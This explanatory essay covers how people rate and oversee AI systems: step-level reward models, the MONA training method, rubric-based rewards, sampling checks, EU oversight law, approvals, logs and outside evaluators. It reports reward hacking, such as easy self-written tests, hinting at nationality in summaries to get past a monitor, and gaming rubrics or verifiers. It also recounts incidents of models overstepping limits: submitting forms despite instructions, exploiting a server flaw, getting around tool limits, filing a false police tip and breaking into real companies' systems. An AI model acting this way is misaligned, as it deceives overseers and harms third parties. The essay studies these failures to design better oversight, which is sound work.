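A solution to a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so a rater who sees only that the answer is right may wrongly assume that the argument is sound. OpenAI avoided this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) by having people mark solutions step by step, collecting about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. Raters marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative one. They knew the correct final answer but didn't have a model solution; seeing one might have biased them towards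 its approach.

The researchers trained one reward model on these marks and another on whether the final answer was right. Each model then chose the best of 100 attempts at each question from recent science and mathematics exams. The model trained on step marks chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, but step marking also did better in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions, with a large model supplying the marks. The experiments tested only the choice among finished solutions, and the researchers didn't use the marks to train the model that wrote those solutions.

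Step marking fails when a wrong step looks right. In one solution, the reward model accepted a step that miscounted the ways two people could exchange balls of the same colour. Alice moves a coloured ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves one back. The step gives five ways, one for each colour, but after Alice's move Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from, so there are ten.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, a five-step solution scores 0.77 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36. They note that this slightly penalizes long solutions. Training a model on this score could encourage it to combine several easy steps into one that is harder to check.

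Marking by hand is expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes step labels generated by software and checkers trained with the help of formal proof tools. It also proposes a third substitute, in which a program tests each step against fixed rules. Trained checkers can have systematic errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit them, which makes such checkers risky as the main source of reward.

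### Rewarding what the overseer can foresee

Rating every step may still not prevent a harmful plan, because steps that look fine separately can be harmful in combination. For example, a coding agent might write easy tests and then write poor code that passes them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to remove the reward for such plans and tests it on small models.

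In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step earns credit for the rewards that come after it. Suppose an agent writes tests, then writes code and is rewarded for the share of tests it passes. The overseer can tell whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover the difficult cases, and gives both thorough and easy tests 0.9. If the code passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones, the total reward is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so training favours easy tests.

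MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to. In the example, both sets of tests score 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy. The overseer now judges whether the step looks like a useful next one, and that judgment doesn't depend on a later result that the agent may have arranged.

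In the experiment with tests and code, the agent trained in the ordinary way scored higher on the tests it had written, while the MONA agent did better on good tests that neither had seen. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them based on the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which got past an AI monitor. AI models, not people, supplied the judgments in both experiments.

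MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to deceive the overseer. In one step, an agent can write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right outputs without solving the problem, flatter the user, or argue persuasively for a bad step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The drawback is that an overseer won't approve a brilliant move if they can't see the point of it. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

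MONA seems to conflict with hindsight feedback, which has raters judge advice after seeing a simulated outcome. When the researchers based approval on the outcome of a simulated loan decision, the model learned to hint at nationality again. Whether raters see the outcome should depend on who controls the measurement. A shopping assistant can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so seeing the outcome improves the rating. An agent that writes its own tests can change what counts as success, so it is safer to judge the tests before anyone runs them.

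### When the rater can't tell

Even a narrow question will sometimes defeat a rater, and a form that allows only "yes" and "no" forces them to guess or take the system's word. Projects have handled this in different ways:

| Project | What raters could do | How the project treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Answer "unsure" | Left these answers out when calculating how often the chatbot broke its rules |
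| GopherCite | Call two answers equally good | Trained the reward model to give each an even chance of winning |
| GopherCite | Need more information than the quotation gave | Counted the answer as unsupported |
| OpenAI's step marking | Mark a step neutral | Postponed the decision, then counted the step as good |
| OpenAI's step marking | Fail to complete the marking | Discarded those marks |

Whether neutral steps counted as good or bad made little difference in OpenAI's experiment. The reward model picked correct solutions 78.2% of the time under the first rule and 77.4% under the second. But the researchers weren't using these marks to train the model that wrote the solutions. A system that is trained on its ratings can learn to produce work that raters mark "cannot tell".

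Suppose a rater gives a fix 1 point if they accept it, 0 if they reject it, and c if they can't tell. If a fix has probability p of being accepted after a proper check, the agent scores p on average for clear work and c for work too confusing to check. Confusing the rater therefore raises the agent's average score whenever p is less than c. If c is half a point, this is true of every fix that is more likely than not to be rejected, and if c is 0, it is never true. Discarding "cannot tell" ratings also encourages confusing work, just as discarding runs with uninformative logs encourages an agent to hide errors.

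How to treat a "cannot tell" rating depends on why the rater can't tell. If no rater could answer the question, such as whether code will be easy to maintain in three years, the project should remove it for every output before training starts. If raters can usually answer it but a particular output makes it too hard, "cannot tell" should count as a failure. *VersaPRM* (2025) includes similar marking instructions, under which a step is bad if checking it takes extensive effort, even if it might be right.

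This penalises some good but difficult work. A project can reduce this problem by sending a random sample of these cases to somebody with more time and using that person's verdict instead. It also needs to stop raters from choosing "cannot tell" to save effort. Before they could start, the people who marked steps for OpenAI had to match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 trial problems. The researchers then mixed more problems with known errors into the work and removed raters whose quality fell too far.

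Systems can abstain too, and it makes sense to give them some credit for doing so. GopherCite could reply "I don't know" whenever its reward model gave the best available answer a low score. When it attempted only 70% of the short factual questions, the share of its answers that were good rose from 80% to about 90%. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones instead of 80 and 20. Avoiding 13 bad answers is worth losing 17 good ones if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good.

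If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.7, a system scores best by answering only when its chance of being marked right is above 70%. This discourages guessing only if the rater can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a persuasive wrong answer usually scores 1, abstaining gains the system nothing.

### How many claims to check

A long report may contain hundreds of claims, each easy to check but too many to check in total. The overseer can check a random sample. If a share f of the claims is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false claim is

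1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the claims are false, a rater who checks 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one false claim, and would need to check 45 to have a 90% chance. If only 1% are false, checking 20 gives an 18% chance, and a 90% chance requires checking 230.

The formula assumes that raters recognise every false claim they check. If they recognise only half, and 5% of the report's claims are false, 20 checks will catch at least one false claim 40% of the time, and 45 checks will do so 68% of the time. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in 20 checks therefore has good evidence that the report isn't mostly invented, but only weak evidence that it is free of errors.

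The overseer, or software that the system can't influence, has to choose which claims to check after the system has submitted its report. Otherwise the system could take care over only the claims that will be checked. Random sampling also gives every claim the same chance of being checked, regardless of its importance. If a report contains 100 claims and one concerns whether the update deletes customers' data, a random sample of 20 will include that claim only 20% of the time. It is better to always check such claims and sample from the rest.

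Spot checks are more useful in training than for judging a single report, because raters may miss a false claim in one report but will catch many like it over thousands. As with audits of whole reports, spot checks discourage false claims only if the average penalty for a false claim is larger than the reward it earns.

### Checklists that experts write in advance

Since 2025, many training projects have used rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. They extend Sparrow's idea from general rules to individual questions. A physician might write that a reply about a feverish baby should say when to seek emergency care. An AI judge then checks thousands of replies against the list and adds up the points:

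reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

When experts write the criteria before any reply exists, no reply can influence their judgment. But an AI judge then rates the replies instead of the experts, so training depends on the AI judge applying each criterion correctly and on the list including what matters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge, and had three leading models check the results. Among the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

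The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds. In over a third of the cases, a criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In others, the judge accepted an answer that only implied the required claim, or that made a different claim on the right topic. The lesson for rubric writers is to put one requirement in each criterion and state exactly what the answer must say.

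### What nobody asks about

Training rewards what the rating form covers, so a project with a better judge may still neglect what matters most if it uses only narrow questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when the strong judge was used in training, AI evaluators with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the model from before training. Completeness had improved, but accuracy, relevance and conciseness had declined.

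*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a starker case in medicine. Training a small model on a rubric raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that practising clinicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in a long text. An AI judge did all the scoring, but two AI judges without any rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

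Adding up points caused much of the damage. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. A reply that leaves out "call an ambulance" but meets the other nine criteria scores 9 out of 10, while a short reply that includes it and meets four others scores 5. The researchers measured this incentive by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a simple rewording changed it.

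They then grouped the same criteria, counting a group only if the reply met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss on the clinicians' criteria. Their full method also cancels a group's points if the reply does something specified as unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, far below the untrained model's 54.1. In the ambulance example, grouping that criterion with two others would lower the long reply's score from 0.9 to 0.7, which is still higher than the short reply's score. A criterion this important needs to be a condition for getting any reward.

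*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step so that a model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Hiding criteria can't add one that nobody thought of, and repairing a rubric can add it only if someone or something notices that it's missing.

The broad question "Is this answer good?" is still better used to find what the narrow questions miss than to rate answers for training, because a rater who can't judge the whole answer may have to take the system's word for it. Sparrow's general rule about harm, for example, turned up the 19 conversations that no other rule covered. A project can put the broad question to a few people with plenty of time and use what they find to revise the form, but keep their answers out of the reward.

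Narrow questions about a system's claims create a further problem, because the system controls how many claims it makes. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied this problem in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, using an AI agent that designed prediction programs and explained its choices. When the agent claimed that a piece of data was important, a verifier removed that data, retrained the program and measured how much accuracy fell. The agent's score was the average fall across all its claims.

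Suppose the agent makes eight claims. Contradicting any one of the first four lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, and contradicting any of the others changes nothing. The agent's score is the average drop, which is 1 point. If the agent leaves out the four claims that had no effect, its score doubles, although the program is the same. If it then leaves out three of the remaining four, the score stays at 2 points, but the reader learns much less.

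When the researchers explained the scoring and told the agent to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of six tasks. It didn't learn to do this on its own, even when the verifier's score counted for far more than usual. This failure is only mildly reassuring, because the agent received no feedback on how many claims it made and had at most 38 attempts per run. Lee and colleagues attribute the result largely to the set-up. Reinforcement learning with many thousands of attempts would be a harder test.

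Letting the agent consult the verifier before submitting its explanation had a more worrying effect. On four tasks, the agent made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, though most of these changes were small. On one of them, predicting credit risk, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the explanation's score on data the agent hadn't seen fell from 0.034 to 0.016. The way the verifier scored small programs may explain part of the fall. The experiment used one model and three runs per condition, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens.

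Telling the system in advance which results to report also helps, as long as a missing result counts as a failure. The system can still say less about everything else, but tracking the number of claims it makes separately from the share that pass will at least show when it does.

### A new form for the coding agent

Suppose a company pays contractors to rate a coding agent's bug fixes, and its form asks, "Is this correct and honest?" A contractor with ten minutes can't answer that without leaning on the agent's report. The company can prepare a clean copy of the project, confirm that the steps in the bug report crash the old version, and keep a log that the agent can't edit. Before the agent starts, it also receives a list of results to report, including whether the crash still occurs and whether the tests pass. The contractor can then answer five questions:

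| Question | How the rater answers it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the new version still crash when you follow the steps in the bug report? | Follow them in the clean copy |
| 2. Do all the tests that the project had before the agent started still pass? | Run the original tests in the clean copy |
| 3. Did the agent change any file that its report doesn't mention? | Compare the old and new versions of the project |
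| 4. Do the code and the log bear out the highlighted statement? | Check one statement that software picks at random after the agent has finished |
| 5. Does the report give a result for everything on the list? | Compare the report with the list |

The contractor answers the first two questions before opening the report. They can answer "cannot tell" to any question, and that answer counts against the agent unless a problem with the clean copy or the log caused it.

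The company shouldn't just add up the answers, because with one point per question, a fix that doesn't stop the crash could score four out of five. But if every failed fix scored zero, an agent that couldn't fix the bug would lose nothing by lying about it. The company could give 1 point for a working fix with an accurate report, 0.3 for a failed fix with an accurate report, and zero if the rater finds a false or missing statement. The agent's report says whether the crash still occurs, and the rater has tested this, so a false claim to have stopped the crash scores zero.

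Software could answer most of the first three questions, leaving the contractor more time for the fourth. Checking a statement such as "the crash came from an empty list" takes some understanding of the program. Checking only one statement per report will miss most isolated errors.

Raters now count a fix as "correct" if the program no longer crashes in the reported way and still passes the old tests. No rater judges whether the fix works in situations that neither the bug report nor the tests cover, so that is left to the people who later use the program. Raters now count what the agent wrote as "honest" if it is accurate and complete on the points checked. No human judges whether the agent believed what it wrote or meant to mislead.

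## Supervising systems in use

A rater's mistake affects how later versions of a system behave. Someone who supervises a system in use may have only a moment to stop a mistake from harming somebody, and may be held responsible for it afterwards. Supervisors approve actions before they happen, read logs, check samples of the work and stop systems that go wrong.

### What European law will require

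Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
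- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces;
- stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that they will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

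A company can easily show that a stop button works, but it is much harder to show that an overseer understands a system's limits or resists relying on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check. One is a checklist with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about the risk of over-reliance. A company could tick every item even if its overseers missed every error. The other is to measure how many errors overseers catch, and how often they override the system correctly, while monitoring it for a set time.

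Such tests take expertise and money, and a company may have to repeat them whenever the system or the staff change. Someone must also know which outputs were wrong, and that is difficult when people disagree about what is fair. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

### Evidence that people can't do the job

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches, that people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes.

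Police in London judged three times as many of a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. By contrast, American judges who used algorithms to predict whether defendants would reoffend often overrode recommendations to release people. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

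Green also argues that overseers take the blame for other people's decisions. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

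More encouragingly, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The evidence about judges concerns an unusually hard task, since a judge can't check a prediction about a defendant's future and never learns what a detained person would have done if released. A developer who can run a program is much better able to check it. Green's conclusion is therefore strongest for outputs that the overseer can't check.

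Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This applies the reasonable-demands principle to lawmakers, who would have to establish that people can do a task before relying on them to do it.

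### Hits and false alarms

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An overseer who catches most errors can still make things worse.

A hit is a wrong output the overseer rejects, and a false alarm is a correct output they reject. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, and reverses every decision they reject.

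| | If 1% of decisions are wrong | If 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 100 | 2,000 |
| Hits | 80 | 1,600 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 14% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 515 | 800 |

The overseer cuts the worse system's errors by more than half but multiplies the better system's errors by five. To avoid adding errors to the better system, they would have to reject fewer than about 0.8% of its correct decisions. Even an overseer who gets no worse at the job can therefore go from useful to harmful as a system improves after a company introduces it.

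The count treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly accepting a decision is more than about six times as harmful as wrongly reversing one, the overseer still does more good than harm with the better system. The company could also send rejected decisions to a specialist, who would make 575 extra checks to correct 80 errors. That may be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for film recommendations.

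A company needs to know both rates before it can choose. If 1% of decisions are wrong, it would take about 5,000 decisions to collect 50 errors, and somebody would have to find the ones the overseer missed. Planting 50 errors among the ordinary cases is quicker. If the overseer catches 40, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, and the overseer mustn't be able to recognise them as plants.

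### Building distrust into the role

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies create trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and the division of powers all guard against officials who are incompetent or abuse their position. An organisation can likewise design an overseer's job on the assumption that the overseer may lack the skill to do it, or may be bored, rushed or keen to please an employer.

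Overseers should have to show that they have the skills to do the job. Other measures are needed to deal with bad incentives, such as replacing outside auditors regularly so that they don't depend on one client, and letting people affected by a decision appeal to somebody else. Replacing auditors can conflict with the need for skill, because those who leave take their experience of the system with them.

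Article 14 already applies this idea to systems that identify people from their faces or other biological features. Before anyone acts on a match, two competent people must confirm it separately. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, they will both accept only 4% of false matches, but together they will reject nearly 10% of true ones. The protection is weaker if the second person knows what the first decided. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control where the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law, so the requirement may not cover a case like the Detroit arrest.

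Organisations can also give different people different things to watch. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects one patient's report, a developer who looks for a gradual decline over many patients, and a compliance officer who can require the developer to retrain the system. The radiologist can compare a report with the scan, but has little chance of noticing that the system has become slightly worse for one group of patients.

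### Approving actions in advance

When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the developer can read the command itself rather than trust the agent's description. If the agent says the command deletes old test files but it would delete the whole project folder, the developer can see the difference. The developer learns less from a command that starts a long script, unless they also read the script.

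People approve fewer actions individually as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for newer users.

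Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Users' most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, which gives this interpretation some support. But interruptions can't show how many errors users missed. And if an agent no longer stops to ask, interrupting it is the main way to correct it before it finishes.

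Half of the turns ended within about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a turn that long from start to finish. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. According to TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Claude Code has by default run its tools without asking first since mid-August 2026.

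Developers could reserve their attention for actions that they can't undo, such as emailing a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. But Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data, so the figure partly depends on an AI system's word about the actions of similar systems.

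An agent can also fail to recognise when it should ask. In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. It is safer if the software controlling the browser blocks every submission until a person approves it, because the block doesn't depend on what the agent expects.

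### Reading logs afterwards

A log that an agent can't edit shows which commands the agent ran and which websites it contacted. This can reveal problems that leave no trace in the finished work. In a case Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It then found a security flaw that let it run its own commands on the university's server, and used that to complete the calculations. Somebody who saw only the results might have had no reason to object.

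This was one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In others, models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

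A log is useful only if somebody reads it in time. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a Philadelphia police site's tip form about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

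Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The tip had gone into a spam folder and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only from Anthropic, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports, and called the delay unacceptable. A summary from the model might not have helped, since the model could have truthfully reported completing an example task.

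The number of logs is a large part of the problem. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to do the same review.

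The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a search that detects 80% of such incidents would find all four 41% of the time, and one that detects half would do so 6% of the time. The search may also have been better at finding these four because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. People outside the company could test the method by planting new incidents of different kinds.

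Logs often include the model's written reasoning, which overseers need to treat more cautiously than the record of its actions. SecurityWeek reports that in one of the break-ins, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and consistently gave the same account when asked later. Both accounts come from the model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The network records are better evidence of whose systems it attacked, though they can't show what it believed.

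### Checking a sample

An overseer who can't check everything has to choose what to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to review an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers. They had the students' answers and a sample solution, so they could judge the grades without any explanation from the system. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

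If they had checked 20 answers picked at random, they would have had a minute for each. They would have seen only about a quarter of the wrong grades, but they could have estimated how often the system was wrong and decided whether the whole exam needed regrading. Participants preferred to check more selectively, for example by concentrating on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses. Selective checking can correct more errors in the same time, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of the error rate. An overseer can get both by checking a small random sample alongside the selected cases.

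Random sampling is almost useless for finding very rare events. If each of the four break-ins had filled one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them. Overseers have to search for features of such events, as Anthropic did when it looked for signs of internet access.

### Stopping a system

An overseer who presses a stop button can confirm that it worked without asking the system, by watching whether its commands and network traffic stop. The button must run on something the system can't alter, and somebody should test it in the middle of real tasks. An online shop that halts an agent halfway through an order might charge a customer without recording what they bought, which is why the AI Act refers to a "safe state".

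Knowing when to stop an AI system is harder than stopping it. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began reviewing transcripts and found signs of the first break-ins. The earliest of those incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Software can react sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested newer blocking tools on the cases in its October report, they stopped every one. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the tools would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. The company has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards are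 reliable. This is cruder, but it doesn't depend on recognising a bad action in time.

### How courts review expert agencies

Judges often review the decisions of government agencies that know much more than they do about medicines, aircraft or pollution. An American court usually asks whether the agency followed the required procedure, considered the important evidence and alternatives, and gave reasons that fit the evidence, not whether the court would have made the same decision.

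In 1983 the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency argued that people would detach the belts, so the rule might save few lives. The court rejected the decision partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could notice this gap without estimating how many lives airbags would save.

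In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the national census. The government said the question would help enforce voting rights, but its own records showed that officials had wanted the question before they looked for a reason. Courts generally judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend a decision with better reasons they came up with later.

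An overseer can ask similar questions. A manager who can't read code can still find out whether an agent ran the required tests, whether it tried the alternative the developer asked for, and whether its stated reasons fit the log.

The comparison fails, though. The airbag case reached the court because insurance companies, which understood the subject and had money at stake, challenged the decision. Usually nobody with comparable knowledge challenges an agent's bug fix. An agency must also by law keep records, and its officials can be questioned under oath, whereas a model's written reasons may have had nothing to do with its choice.

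Courts also defer to agencies partly because a legislature gave those agencies the power to decide. Nobody has given a coding agent that authority, and a developer has no reason to accept a broken program merely because the agent followed the right procedure. The comparison works better for the organisation that uses the AI system. A hospital or welfare office can be required to publish its reasons for adopting a system and its evidence that staff can oversee it, which is close to what Green proposes.

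### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most people affected by an AI company's decisions can't inspect its systems, so they depend largely on what the company tells them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what its own risk assessment staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

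Anthropic has given the METR team company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may tell readers that something is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Without that notice, readers might not know about the gap and so couldn't draw any conclusion from it.

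Anthropic's middle tier of evaluators receives less information than METR but can publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If a company can block publication, a lack of critical reports is weak evidence that its evaluators found nothing wrong.

UA.News reports that by October, OpenAI had also promised to bring in outside evaluators. Their findings will be more useful to the public if they can publish without OpenAI's approval, and if OpenAI can't delay a report until after it has released the model.

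Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

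Even so, preparing for an outside evaluation can expose a problem before the evaluator reads any files. Anthropic was collecting material to share with METR when it found the transcripts that its July search had missed, and so learned of the fourth break-in.
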